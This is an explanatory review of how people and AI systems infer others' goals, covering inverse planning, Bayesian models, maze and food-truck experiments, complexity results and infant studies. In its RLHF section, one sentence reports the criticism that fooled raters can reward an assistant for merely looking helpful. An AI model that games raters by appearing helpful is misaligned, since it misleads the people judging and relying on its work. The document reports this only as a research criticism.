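# How people infer others' goals cheaply, and what AI preference inference can borrow

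## Inferring what someone wants from what they do

Goal inference means working out what someone is trying to achieve from what they do. People do it all day, mostly without noticing. When a friend gets up and fills the kettle, anyone watching would guess that she wants a cup of tea. Psychologists count that guess as an example of theory of mind, or mindreading, which means attributing goals, beliefs and other mental states to someone to explain or predict what they do. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) care about the same ability because a machine that helps people has to find out what they want, and people rarely say that in full.

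It is easy to guess that she wants tea, but the evidence is thin. Filling a kettle is also the first step towards making coffee, a hot-water bottle or a pan of pasta. She may be making the tea for someone else, or escaping a dull conversation. In *Activity, Plan, and Goal Recognition*, a review of recognition systems for robots, Van-Horenbeke and Peer (2021) point out that similar movements can serve different goals, and different movements the same goal. Lifting a leg can look almost the same in a ballet and in a fight, while standing on tiptoe and climbing on a chair look nothing alike but may both be ways to reach a high shelf. Several answers to what she wants can also be correct at once, because goals nest inside one another. A full kettle is the goal of turning on the tap and a step towards the tea, which may itself be a step towards staying awake until midnight.

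Watching someone for longer rules out some explanations of their behaviour, but it never leaves only one. Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026) observe in *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* that any finite record of behaviour fits many combinations of mental states. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) name two things an observer also needs to guess well in *Action understanding as inverse planning*: strong prior knowledge of what goes on in people's minds, and the ability to search a possibly very large space of explanations.

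### Goals, beliefs, preferences and rewards

A goal is a state of the world that an agent (anyone or anything that acts) is trying to bring about, such as a hot cup of tea on the table. A belief is what the agent takes to be true, rightly or wrongly. Actions depend on both. If a friend wants tea and doesn't know the tea tin is empty, she will still fill the kettle. An observer who has seen the empty tin, but overlooks that she doesn't know about it, may conclude that she wants something other than tea.

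*Theory of mind as inverse reinforcement learning* (Jara-Ettinger, 2019) has a good example of the same slip. Someone waiting alone in a coffee shop for a friend suspects that the friend lost track of time, then remembers that the shop has a second branch beside her office. The new explanation changes only what she believed about the meeting place, not her wish to meet.

It is hard to tell tastes from beliefs using behaviour alone. Doering and colleagues simulated walkers who choose among 24 places, where each walker has fixed tastes and a list of the places it believes are open. Their model compares a walker's long-run habits with its recent trips. If the walker has stopped going to a favourite place, it may believe the place is closed. This inference is sound in the simulation because tastes never change, but a real person might stop going because they no longer like the place.

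A preference is a ranking of options, such as tea over coffee. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) calls it a "thin" concept because a ranking leaves out the reasons behind it. A ranking also leaves out how much the agent cares. A reward function includes this by giving each state or action a number for how much the agent wants it, and the agent tries to maximize the total over time. Suppose tea is worth 5 to a friend, coffee is worth 4, and a trip to the shop is worth -2. With no tea in the house, she will make coffee, because coffee gives her 4 and going out for tea would give her only 3. An observer who treats her choice as a ranking will wrongly conclude that she prefers coffee. Liu and colleagues (2017) give a similar example, in which someone reaching for an apple might prefer a banana, but not enough to go out and buy one.

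A goal is a simple case of a reward function, in which every state except one carries a small penalty and reaching that state ends the penalties. Jara-Ettinger notes that different modellers have interpreted the reward function as a goal, as a desire and as an intention tied to one context. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* says that an ordinary reward function expresses the wish to keep a promise badly, because the value of keeping a promise depends on what happened earlier and the function depends only on the present state and action.

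### A model of acting, run backwards

To infer wants from actions, an observer needs a model of how wants lead to actions. The usual one is the Markov decision process, or MDP, which has four parts. States (*s*) describe the situation, such as the kettle being empty and the friend being at the sink. Actions (*a*) are what the agent can do in a given state. Transitions, T(s′ | s, a), give the probability that action *a* in state *s* leads to state s′. Rewards or costs, R(s, a), give the value to the agent of taking action *a* in state *s*. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, so the state must include anything from the past that still matters. A policy is a rule for choosing actions in each state, and planning means finding a good policy.

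Baker and colleagues used a simple MDP for their experiments, in which people watched a dot move through a maze. The state holds the positions of the walls, the marked objects and the dot. The dot can stay put or move one square in any of eight directions. The reward is −1 for standing still or moving straight, and −√2 for moving diagonally, which covers a distance of √2. These negative rewards stop when the dot reaches its goal, so a rational agent takes the shortest path. Golf is more complex because, although every shot has a reward of −1, the transitions are uncertain, and even a well-chosen shot can land in the rough.

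Planning goes from a goal to actions. The observer has the actions and wants the goal, and Bayes' rule is the standard way to turn the one into the other:

P(goal | actions, environment) ∝ P(actions | goal, environment) × P(goal | environment)

The last term is the prior, the probability of each goal before the agent acts. The middle term is the likelihood, the probability of these actions if the agent had that goal. Multiplying the two for each candidate goal and rescaling the results to add up to 1 gives the posterior, the probability of each goal given the actions. The sign ∝ means that the formula leaves out only the rescaling.

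Suppose, with invented numbers, that the observer starts with probabilities of 0.5 for tea, 0.4 for coffee and 0.1 for a hot-water bottle. Filling the kettle is about equally likely under all three, so the posterior is about the same as the prior. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) state the general point in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* that a robot learns nothing about which of two goals a person has from an action that both goals make equally likely. Now the friend reaches for the tea tin, which she would do with probability 0.8 if she wanted tea and 0.1 otherwise. Multiplying these likelihoods by the priors gives 0.40, 0.04 and 0.01, which rescale to roughly 0.89, 0.09 and 0.02.

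How much an action reveals about someone's goal depends on what else they could have done in that environment. If there is an espresso machine next to the kettle, filling the kettle suggests that the person doesn't want coffee, because someone who did would probably have used the machine.

### Two histories of the same problem

Psychologists were the first to study how people infer goals from actions. In 1944 Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a short film of moving geometric shapes, and viewers saw a large triangle chasing two smaller figures that helped each other get away. Viewers seem to expect agents to choose the actions that most efficiently achieve their desires given their beliefs, an expectation the philosopher Daniel Dennett later described. In 1995 György Gergely and colleagues argued that infants already have a simpler version of this expectation, which relates actions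 to goals and surroundings but not to beliefs.

The engineering side began with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. In 1998, Stuart Russell posed the reverse problem of recovering the reward function from behaviour that is already optimal, and *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) gave methods for solving it. Ng and Russell faced the kettle problem, since many reward functions can make the same behaviour optimal. As a rule of thumb for choosing among them, they preferred the reward function under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by the widest margin.

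Baker and colleagues combined the two lines of work. They modeled the psychologists' expectation of efficiency as planning in an MDP, inverted the model with Bayes' rule (hence "inverse planning"), and compared the results with people's guesses. According to them, no one had tested earlier computational models based on rationality in this way. Ten years later, Jara-Ettinger reviewed theory of mind as a form of inverse reinforcement learning.

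Psychologists are satisfied if a model guesses as people do, mistakes included, whereas engineers need the right answer about the person. Engineers therefore rely heavily on the person acting effectively. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) call this a big limitation, since people are often still learning how to get what they want. If a guest in an unfamiliar kitchen opens three wrong cupboards, an observer who assumes she is acting effectively might conclude that she wanted to open those cupboards. The researchers prove that some methods have guarantees when the observer watches someone improve over time, and that in other cases no guarantee is possible.

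### What "cheap" can mean

People seem to do all this at very little cost, but cost can mean three separate things here.

One measure is how much of someone's behaviour the observer has to see. In the kitchen, the observer needed to see two actions, and the first contributed nothing. For a helper, this measure is often the one that matters most, because a correct guess is useless if it arrives after the tea is made.

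Inference also takes a lot of computation. To calculate the likelihood in Bayes' rule, the observer has to work out what a person with a given goal would do, and repeat this for every other goal on the list. Jara-Ettinger gives this amount of computation as the reason inverse reinforcement learning had seen limited practical use.

The remaining burden is preparation, the learning or engineering done in advance. A neural network can learn to map actions directly to goals and then answer quickly, but it needs examples first. Jara-Ettinger estimated in 2019 that the best such network took 32 million labelled examples to match the goal inference of a six-month-old, equivalent to an infant seeing almost 175,000 labelled episodes a day. Assistants built today usually start from a language model that someone else has already trained, so the figure is out of date as a measure of what a new system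 needs, but it still shows how much prior training a fast answer can depend on.

Preparation also includes work that people do by hand. *Robots That Take Initiative* (2026) says that one family of household robots, which infer a goal and then plan around it, need the full set of possible goals beforehand, and past actions labelled with the goals they served. Somebody has to write that list and add those labels. Even then, the robot can't infer what the friend wants if nobody thought to put it on the list.

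### Inferring while helping, and training on ratings

Reward inference, or preference inference, means estimating a person's reward function from what they do or say. An assistant must help before it knows for certain what would help. For example, if someone has filled a kettle, a household robot could fetch a mug (right for both tea and coffee), ask which drink they want, or wait to see which tin they reach for. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) formalised this problem as a game in which the human and the robot share the human's reward function, but the robot does not know it at the start.

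Most chatbots learned to be helpful in another way, through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) describes the steps. People rank alternative answers, and a separate reward model learns from thousands of these comparisons to predict human judgments. The language model then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable.

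RLHF, like the assistant in the game, involves an inferred reward function. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* groups RLHF with inverse reinforcement learning because both fit a reward function to human choices. In RLHF, developers fit the function to raters' judgments of finished answers and then train the assistant to score well on it. In assistant-style inference, the assistant is instead uncertain what its current user wants from the task, and keeps inferring this as it works.

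*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) uses this to make two criticisms of RLHF. Raters can be fooled, so the training can reward an assistant for merely looking helpful. And an assistant rewarded for each answer separately has little reason to ask a question or admit doubt, since raters rarely like a question best. The second criticism applies to scoring single replies, and developers can score whole conversations instead. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026), the researchers extract a goal from each of many stored conversations and give it to a language model that plays the user. The assistant sees only the conversation, and a judge that knows the goal decides whether the assistant met it. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) describes a similar method for image requests,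 in which some details are deleted from a full description and the assistant is rewarded for those it recovers from a simulated user who may run out of patience. Both methods still train on scores, but the score depends on finding out what the user wanted.

The assistant in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) infers what the user wants while it is in use. A language model proposes a handful of things the user might mean and weights each by how well it fits the conversation. The assistant then simulates the user's likely answers to a possible question, and asks it only if the expected improvement outweighs the user's effort in reading and replying. On household planning tasks with simulated users, it satisfied 56–59% of preferences, against 44% for an assistant fine-tuned to ask clarifying questions, and asked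 about a fifth as many questions. The method needs no additional training of the language model, but it uses more computation when deployed because it repeats the proposing, weighting and simulating for every decision to ask or act.

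## Inverse planning and what it costs

The kitchen example used an invented probability, 0.8, that someone who wants tea will reach for the tea tin. Inverse planning is a method for calculating such probabilities. The goals it infers in simple settings are close to the ones people guess, but in complicated settings the calculation can take far too long to finish.

### From a list of goals to a posterior

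The observer begins with a list of candidate goals and a prior probability for each. For every goal on the list, the observer then makes a plan, which means working out how good each action would be for someone with that goal. Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe, in *Bayesian models of human action understanding*, give each action a score:

Q(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) − C(a)

C(a) is the cost of taking action *a*. V(s′) is the value of the next state, which here is minus the expected cost of the rest of the journey. The sum averages over the states the action might lead to. Each goal has its own V and Q, because standing next to the tea tin is valuable only to someone who wants tea.

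A common way to find V is value iteration. The observer gives every state a rough value, then repeatedly recalculates each value from those of the neighbouring states until the values stop changing.

If people always took the best action, a single odd step would rule a goal out completely. People dither and misjudge distances, so the model needs some tolerance, and the Boltzmann rule supplies it by turning scores into probabilities:

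P(a | s, goal) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, a′))

The sum in the denominator runs over every action available in that state. The parameter β (beta) sets how reliably the person picks the best one. At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β rises the best action becomes almost certain. Only the differences between scores matter, so when β is above zero, an action becomes less likely the further its score falls below the best. Someone who acts this way is called Boltzmann-rational.

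Finally, the observer applies Bayes' rule, with the probabilities of all the observed actions multiplied together as the likelihood:

P(goal | actions) ∝ P(goal) × P(a₁ | s₁, goal) × P(a₂ | s₂, goal) × …

Suppose a walker reaches a junction where she can go up or right, and she goes up. Her total path is then 6 steps long if she is heading for goal A and 8 if she is heading for goal B. Going right would have made it 8 steps for A and 6 for B.

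If she wants A and β is 1, going up has a weight of exp(−6), about 0.00248, and going right has a weight of exp(−8), about 0.00034. The probability of going up is 0.00248 / (0.00248 + 0.00034), or 0.88. If she wants B, the same calculation gives going up a probability of 0.12. With equal priors, the posterior for A after one step up is 0.88.

With β at 0.25, the two weights are exp(−1.5) and exp(−2), and the posterior for A is only 0.62. The walker has made the same move, but the observer now assumes she is more careless and so learns less from it. If a second junction offers the same choice and she again takes the way that favours A, the posterior rises to 0.98 at β = 1 and 0.73 at β = 0.25. The posterior also depends on the prior. An observer who started out 90% sure of B would give A a probability of only 0.45 after one step at β = 1.

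The example uses the shortest paths. In the full model, V also accounts for the walker's future slips, so the expected distance for each route is somewhat greater than its length.

### People watching dots in mazes

In 2009, Baker and colleagues tested whether people's guesses follow this calculation. They told 16 participants that they were watching videos of intelligent aliens, each heading for one of three goals marked A, B and C. In each video, a dot moved part of the way through a maze and stopped. The participants picked the most likely goal, then rated the other two against it on a nine-point scale from "equally likely" to "extremely unlikely". The 99 videos varied the path, the position of goal C, and whether a wall had a gap in it.

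The researchers compared the ratings with three versions of inverse planning, which differ in the goals they allow. In their example, a woman walking down a street suddenly turns and runs back the other way. The fixed-goal version allows only one explanation, that she has had the same destination all along and is getting there erratically. In the changing-goal version, she could have changed her mind. This version adds a small probability, at every step, that the agent switches to another goal, so older evidence gradually counts for less. The subgoal version allows one stop on the way to the final goal, so she may have posted a letter and now be heading to her next destination.

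They also tested an alternative that needs no planning over the whole path. Under this "last movement" heuristic, the goal is probably whatever the dot last moved towards. It is the extreme case of the changing-goal version, in which the agent may pick a new goal after every step and everything before the latest move is irrelevant.

A second experiment, with 16 new participants and 95 clips, showed a longer path and asked what the alien's goal had been at an earlier point on it. In the third, 23 people watched up to four complete journeys by the same alien and predicted which of two routes it would take from a new starting place. The table gives the correlation between each model and the participants' average answers, where 1 is a perfect match. To keep a model from scoring well just because it was flexible, the researchers fitted its parameters on some clips and scored it on others.

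| Task | Fixed goal | Changing goal | Subgoals | Last movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal at the moment the dot stops | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Goal at an earlier point | 0.57 | 0.95 | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| Route from a new starting place | −0.03 | 0.54 | 0.96 | 0.54 |

In the first row, the simple heuristic does almost as well as the best planning model. In most of the clips, a dot goes fairly directly to one place, and every method gives nearly the same answer. The methods differ more on the clips with a gap in the wall.

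In these clips the dot starts on one side of a wall, with A and B in the upper and lower corners on the other side. Going round the top of the wall is an efficient way to reach A. When the wall is solid, it is also the best way to reach B, so people who watched a dot take this path rated A and B about equally likely to be its goal. When the wall had a gap, a dot heading for B could have gone through it. People who saw the dot go round the top anyway rated B much less likely, well before the dot had turned towards either corner.

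Later in the path, the dot's last few moves fitted A and B equally well. Participants still thought A nearly twice as likely because they remembered the dot's earlier route, while the last-movement heuristic rated the two goals almost equal. In some clips the dot then turned towards B, and participants immediately switched to B. The changing-goal version switched too, but the fixed-goal version still predicted A because of all the earlier evidence.

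This is much better evidence for inverse planning than the overall correlations are. The gap can affect an observer's guess about B only if the observer has some idea of what going to B would have involved. A rule about the dot's direction of travel doesn't include that information, and tuning the rule can't add it.

Explaining the third experiment required subgoals because the dots detoured through an unmarked spot on the way to a marked goal. One small detour could be a slip. The same detour from several starting points, with no wall to explain it, suggests that the agent means to visit that spot, and people became more confident of this with each journey. The subgoal model reproduces this pattern because a goal with a stop in it fits a crooked path better, but each possible stop needs evidence to overcome its low prior. The prior is low because there are so many possible stops. In an earlier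 experiment by Baker and colleagues, 16 people watched a mouse run to cheese through the same unmarked point each time, and they also became more confident with each run that the detour was deliberate.

Baker and colleagues used one set of goals for two experiments and another for the third. To check that they weren't just picking whichever model fit, they tested which version best explained the movements of the dots, leaving out the participants' ratings. In each experiment, an ideal observer who had seen all the clips would have chosen the version that also matched people best.

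β is harder to interpret. The researchers did not measure it; they chose the value that best fitted the ratings. In the first experiment the best value was 0.5 for the fixed-goal version and 2 for the changing-goal version. An observer who can't imagine a change of mind has to put every change of direction down to carelessness.

### Adding beliefs and effort

The aliens in the mazes could see everything, so the observer did not have to infer what they believed. *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) removed that simplification. In the experiment, a student leaves his office to find lunch. Three food trucks (Korean, Lebanese and Mexican) sometimes come to campus, but there are only two parking spots, and a building hides one of them. The student can see the Korean truck in the other spot. He walks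 past it and round the building, finds the Lebanese truck, turns back and buys Korean food.

People who watched this concluded that he wanted Mexican food most and had expected to find the Mexican truck behind the building, even though that truck appears nowhere in the scene. To infer this by inverse planning, the observer needs a larger model of the student, called a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). In this model, the student sees whatever is in his line of sight, updates his beliefs by Bayes' rule, and plans from them. The observer inverts the model to judge how well each combination of tastes and starting beliefs explains what the student did.

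Sixteen participants rated the student's desires and initial beliefs in the 73 scenarios that the researchers analysed. The model's correlation with their average ratings was 0.91 for desires and 0.78 for beliefs. In a version of the model where the student always knows where the trucks are, the correlations fell to 0.72 for desires and about zero for beliefs. In another, which had no penalty for walking, they were 0.75 and 0.10. A set of rules that turned the student's movements directly into ratings, with ten weights fitted to the data, did about as well as the full model on beliefs (0.77) but worse on desires (0.62).

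The 0.91 for desires is a bit less impressive than it looks. The 73 scenarios come in seven basic types, such as "goes straight to the near truck" and "checks behind the building and comes back". The model predicts the differences between types well, but once the researchers controlled for type, its predictions for individual scenarios had almost no relation to people's ratings of desires (a partial correlation of 0.07). Those ratings hardly varied within a type, so the model's predictions of desires at that level are untested. Its predictions of beliefs within a type were somewhat informative.

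A second experiment reversed the problem. The 176 online participants knew the walker's tastes but not where three food carts stood, and had to infer the layout from how he searched. The model again reached 0.91, compared with 0.61 for rules based on movement, even though those rules now had 48 weights. People can evidently use someone's behaviour to learn about the world as well as about the person, as a passer-by does when inferring something about the inside of a building from a crowd hurrying out.

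Both models treat effort as a cost, mostly distance. Jara-Ettinger, Gweon and colleagues (2016), in *The Naïve Utility Calculus*, make effort central. They propose that people, from early childhood, expect others to choose whatever gives the most utility:

utility = reward − cost

If no plan has a reward greater than its cost, the person does nothing, and the observer can learn from that too. An observer who knows either the costs or the rewards can infer the other from the person's choice.

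Five-year-olds can infer what someone likes by considering the effort each choice takes, and infer what someone can do by considering what they like. In one study, they saw a puppet choose crackers over cookies when both were equally far away, and cookies over crackers when the cookies were closer. Although the puppet had chosen each food once, the children said it preferred crackers, the food it chose when distance made no difference. In another study, one puppet liked crackers more than cookies and a second liked both the same. The crackers were on a high box and the cookies on a low one, and both puppets took cookies. When asked which puppet couldn't climb, children picked the one that preferred crackers, though neither had tried. That puppet had a reason to climb, so its choice of cookies suggested that it couldn't. The other had no reason to climb even if it could.

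Children also consider effort when they judge character. Two-year-olds watched one puppet work a musical toy at the first attempt and another succeed only after several. When both puppets then refused to help a parent with the toy, the toddlers judged the less skilful one to be nicer. Helping would have been harder for that puppet, so its refusal was weaker evidence that it didn't care.

Because observers can adjust both sides of the subtraction, they can explain the same action in several ways. Someone who walks to a distant café may love the coffee, find walking easy, or enjoy the walk itself. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues suggest that people start by assuming that actions are costly and outcomes rewarding, and consider other explanations only when that assumption fails. The researchers also stress that their theory describes what people assume about each other. Economists have long known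 that people don't reliably maximise utility, so an assistant that assumes they do may infer the wrong preferences.

### Counting the cost

For a basic observer, the amount of computation is roughly

number of goals × effort of planning for one goal × number of time steps

The last factor applies in full when the observer plans afresh after each action. In a small maze, the observer can plan once per goal and then look up the scores, because value iteration scores every action in every square. When there are too many states to cover in advance, the observer has to plan again from the person's current state. With 50 possible goals, two seconds of planning for each and 20 observed actions, planning takes 2,000 seconds, or more than half an hour, to interpret what may have been a minute of activity in a kitchen.

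Planning in the mazes from the 2009 experiments takes little computation. A grid of 17 by 9 squares has 153 squares with up to nine actions in each, so one round of value iteration checks at most 1,377 pairs of square and action. If the values settle after 20 rounds, three goals need about 83,000 checks, which a laptop can do in well under a second.

Each factor can grow quickly, though. In the third maze experiment, any square could be a goal or a subgoal, so a 17-by-8 grid allows up to 18,496 pairs of subgoal and goal. The observer can save some effort by planning a route to each square once and joining the routes, but still has to compare all the pairs with what the agent did.

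Planning effort grows with the number of states, which doubles with every yes-or-no fact a state has to include. A kitchen in which 20 objects can each be in place or missing has more than a million states.

Beliefs make this worse in two ways. The observer must now pair each possible desire with each possible starting belief, so ten of each makes 100 candidates. Planning for a single candidate is also harder, because the plan must include an action for every state of knowledge. In the food-cart experiment there were 24 possible arrangements of the world, and a belief assigned a probability to each, so there were infinitely many possible beliefs. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that finding the best plan in a POMDP is intractable in general, meaning that the computation needed grows much faster than the size of the problem. They used approximate methods, which were fast enough for campuses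 with two or three parking spots, and they point out that newer ones can handle some problems with millions of states.

People also have goals about other people. In *Help or Hinder*, Ullman, Baker and colleagues extended inverse planning to cases in which one agent helps or obstructs another, for example in getting up a hill. A helper wants the other agent to reach its goal, so to predict what the helper will do, the observer must first work out what that goal is and how the other agent will pursue it. Two agents in a maze of 153 squares have 23,409 joint positions and 81 pairs of moves. If each agent also reasons about what the other is thinking, that adds another layer of planning inside the first.

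In *A computational-level explanation of the speed of goal inference*, Blokpoel, Kwisthout and colleagues (2013) proved that inverse planning is NP-hard in general. This means that no known algorithm can do it quickly on every input, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Zeppi and Blokpoel (2017), in *Mindshaping the world can make mindreading tractable*, illustrate how fast running time can grow, using a computer that takes a hundredth of a millisecond per operation. If the number of operations is the square of the input size, an input of size 50 takes 25 milliseconds. If the number doubles with each extra unit of input, the same input takes 130,312 days, or about 357 years.

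An NP-hard problem can still be easy when certain features of the input are small. Blokpoel and colleagues looked for the features that make goal inference easy, and Zeppi and Blokpoel set out the results for five of them:

- the number of actions the observer has seen
- the number of different actions available at each point
- the number of goals the person is pursuing at once
- the number of possibilities for each of those goals
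- how far the best explanation falls short of certainty

Inferring a person's goals is tractable if each goal has few possibilities and either the person pursues few goals at once or the behaviour points clearly to one explanation. Seeing only a few actions from a small repertoire isn't enough, even with a limit on either the number of simultaneous goals or the possibilities for each goal, but not both.

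The first combination needs both limits because the number of possibilities becomes very large if either is dropped. A person pursuing five goals, each with ten possibilities, could have any of 100,000 sets of goals in mind. Five goals with 1,000 possibilities each give 10¹⁵ sets, and 50 goals with only two possibilities each give about the same number. In the second combination, an observer can discard most of the alternatives early because one explanation is so much more likely than the rest.

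Both combinations include a short list of possibilities for each goal, so explaining why people are fast requires explaining what keeps that list short. Zeppi and Blokpoel looked for the explanation in culture. The philosopher Tadeusz Zawidzki has argued that teaching, imitation and social norms make people behave alike, and so make them easier to read. These pressures could plausibly reduce the number of actions people use, the number of goals they pursue together and the ambiguity of what they do. But Zeppi and Blokpoel found no known cultural mechanism that shortens the list of possible goals. Even people who share all their goals with their neighbours may share an enormous number of them. The alternative is that something in the observer's own mind picks out the relevant goals, but how a mind does that is an old and unsolved problem.

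Approximation alone doesn't explain how people manage inverse planning, since for some problems even a good approximation is intractable. But NP-hardness describes the worst inputs, which may be rare in everyday life. The maze experiments didn't include such inputs, because each alien had one goal at a time and, in the first two experiments, only three possible destinations, so exact inverse planning was easy. The experiments that most strongly support the model therefore don't show how people infer goals when inverse planning takes a lot of computation.

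### What a matching answer leaves open

A high correlation shows that people's answers change with the evidence roughly as the calculation predicts. In the gap clips, it also shows that people take alternatives into account. It doesn't show that people reach their answers by running value iteration.

Baker and colleagues say this explicitly in the 2017 study. They follow the vision scientist David Marr in distinguishing the problem a mind solves (the computational level) from the procedure it uses to solve it (the algorithmic level), and they claim to describe only the problem. Their program tracks every combination of belief and desire at once. A person watching the hungry student could instead start with no opinion about his beliefs, work out his tastes from the whole walk, and then use those tastes to guess what he had expected to find. This takes less work and may give much the same ratings.

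The 2009 study leaves a different question about procedure unanswered. People might hold a theory that others act efficiently, or they might imagine having the goal themselves and use their own ability to plan to work out what they would do. Baker and colleagues say their model is compatible with either. They propose testing this by measuring how people plan their own routes in a maze and checking whether the same quirks appear in how they interpret other people's routes.

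The correlations also compare the model with the mean rating across participants. Participants could give graded ratings, but the averages alone can't show how graded each person's opinion was. Suppose that 10 of 16 people were certain the walker at the junction wanted A and the other six were certain she wanted B. Their average rating for A would be 0.63, almost exactly the posterior at β = 0.25, though none of them would have held a graded opinion or considered more than one goal.

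The experiments also gave people a good deal of help. Letters marked the possible goals, so people didn't have to come up with the candidates themselves, and the complexity results suggest that coming up with them is the crucial part. The instructions also said that the dots were intelligent and heading somewhere.

Harder tasks make it possible to tell inference procedures apart, because shortcuts begin to show in people's answers. The abstract of *Modeling Human Inference of Others' Intentions in Complex Situations* reports that perfect inverse planning stops matching people when there are many ways to reach the same goal, and proposes that people favour explanations in which the plan is easy to predict. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024) used a game in which participants guess which of hundreds of words someone is spelling with lettered blocks. A model that generates a few candidate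 words and tests only those was about as accurate as exact inference over all of them, with a fraction of the computation. It also matched participants better, both in their average guesses and in how much the guesses varied, and like them, it went wrong when the first few letters suggested a misleading word.

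## What infants assume about other people's actions

Experimenters can't give babies the instructions that adults had in the maze experiments, so studying babies helps show which assumptions about action people make without being told. By about six months, infants seem to expect that a person reaching for an object wants that particular object, and that someone heading for a goal will take an easy route to it. Psychologists disagree about where these expectations come from and how rich they are.

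### How looking times work

Most of the evidence comes from timing how long infants look at events. A researcher repeatedly shows an infant the same kind of event until the infant loses interest, which psychologists call habituation, and then alternates two new events. Infants tend to look longer at events they didn't expect, so researchers treat longer looking at one of the two as a sign of surprise.

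Liu and Spelke (2017), in *Six-month-old infants expect agents to minimize the cost of their actions*, used rules typical of the method. Each trial ended once the infant had looked for a total of 60 seconds or looked away for two seconds in a row. Habituation took six to twelve trials and ended when the infant's looking time over the latest three trials fell below half that of the first three. The person timing the looks did not know which event was on the screen, and the parent holding the infant kept their eyes shut.

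Infants also look longer at things they haven't seen before. To control for this, researchers design the test so that the outcome that makes sense looks new and the one that doesn't looks familiar. If infants still look longer at the familiar-looking outcome, novelty can't be the reason.

Even a clear difference in looking time shows only that infants distinguished two events in a way that depended on what they had seen earlier. Researchers need control conditions to rule out simpler explanations, such as a preference for fast movement. When infants look equally long at both events, the result is harder to interpret, because they may have had no expectation, or may have had one and missed something in the display. The groups are also small, often 20 or so infants, and researchers can infer little about any one baby from the averages.

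### Objects, detours and effort

In 1998 Amanda Woodward showed infants a person who repeatedly reached for one of two toys, say a bear on the left rather than a ball on the right. She then swapped the toys. As Woo, Liu and Spelke recount in *Infants rationally infer the goals of other people's reaches*, 6- and 9-month-olds looked longer when the person reached to the same place for the ball than when she reached to the new place for the bear. The infants had apparently taken the bear to be her goal. In later work, Woodward found that 5- and 9-month-olds did not react this way when the back of a hand flopped onto the toy.

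György Gergely and colleagues (1995) studied 12-month-olds' expectations about the route to a goal. An agent jumped over an obstacle to reach an object on the far side. Once the infants were used to this, the researchers removed the obstacle, and the agent either jumped as before or went straight to the object. The infants looked longer at the jump, although they had seen it many times and never seen the straight path. Other infants watched the same jumps with the obstacle beyond the object, where it blocked nothing, and they showed no such difference in the test.

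Gergely and Csibra call this expectation of efficiency, which doesn't depend on attributing beliefs to the agent, the teleological stance. It links a movement, the end state it leads to and the physical constraints of the scene. An observer who knows any two of these can guess the third. Liu and Spelke cite studies in which infants used an agent's path to work out what a hidden part of the scene must look like.

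The 1995 result has simpler explanations, though. Infants might know only that agents go straight to things when nothing is in the way. They might have learned during the experiment that this particular agent was efficient, or that its jumps matched the height of the obstacle. Liu and Spelke designed three experiments, each with 20 six-month-olds, to separate these explanations.

In the first, a red ball with a face set off towards a blue cone, a barrier dropped in front of it, and the ball backed up and jumped over. During habituation, the barriers were 3, 5 or 6 units high and the jumps were 6.5, 8.5 or 9.5. The test barrier was only 1 unit high, and the ball cleared it with either a low jump of 4.5 units, which the infants had never seen, or the familiar jump of 9.5. Both paths curve, so a rule about straight lines can't distinguish them. The infants looked at the high jump for 16.2 seconds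 on average and at the low one for 11.4.

In the second experiment, every barrier landed beyond the cone, so no jump was necessary. Infants looked at the high jump for 11.2 seconds and the low one for 12.8, which was not a reliable difference. This suggests that infants don't just enjoy high jumps, although the contrast with the first experiment loses statistical significance without one unusual infant. In the third experiment, infants watched the same pointless jumps and then saw a low barrier block the ball's way for the first time. They again looked longer at the high jump, for 12.5 seconds compared with 10.2 for the low one.

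The infants in the third experiment had only seen this ball move inefficiently, so they can't have learned from its movements to expect efficiency. They also hadn't learned to expect the height of a jump to match the height of the barrier. The infants in the second experiment saw the same habituation events and were not surprised by a high jump beside a low barrier, as they should have been if those events had taught them to expect a match. Liu and Spelke conclude that six-month-olds expect an agent in a new situation to take the most efficient path, whatever it did before. They add that the infants may judge efficiency only by how long or indirect the path is.

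Later in 2017, Liu and colleagues also asked whether ten-month-olds can use effort to work out what someone wants. The infants saw an agent reach two goals equally often but put more effort into reaching one of them. They then expected the agent to prefer the goal that had taken more effort, whether the obstacle was a higher barrier, a wider gap or a steeper slope. Counting choices could not have revealed this preference, because the counts were equal. But if utility is reward minus effort, an agent that spends 5 units of effort to reach a goal must value it at more than 5.

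### Where the expectations come from

According to one long-standing account, infants learn about other people's goals from their own actions. Three-month-olds can't yet reach for and grasp things, and in Woodward's test they look equally at the two outcomes. In 2005, Jessica Sommerville and colleagues gave three-month-olds Velcro-covered mittens that let them pick up toys by touching them. After some practice, these infants expected a person to keep reaching for the same toy.

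Woo and colleagues raise two objections. If babies experience only light, sound and movement, it isn't clear how they come to understand even their own goals. Infants also make sense of actions they won't be able to perform for months, such as jumping over a barrier. The mittens may instead have taught them that touching an object makes something happen to it. In a 2019 study by Liu and colleagues, three-month-olds with no reaching practice watched a person reach over a barrier to a ball. Once the barrier was gone, they expected the person to reach directly if the person's touch had seemed to make the ball light up and play a sound, but not if the hand had stopped short and the ball had lit up by itself.

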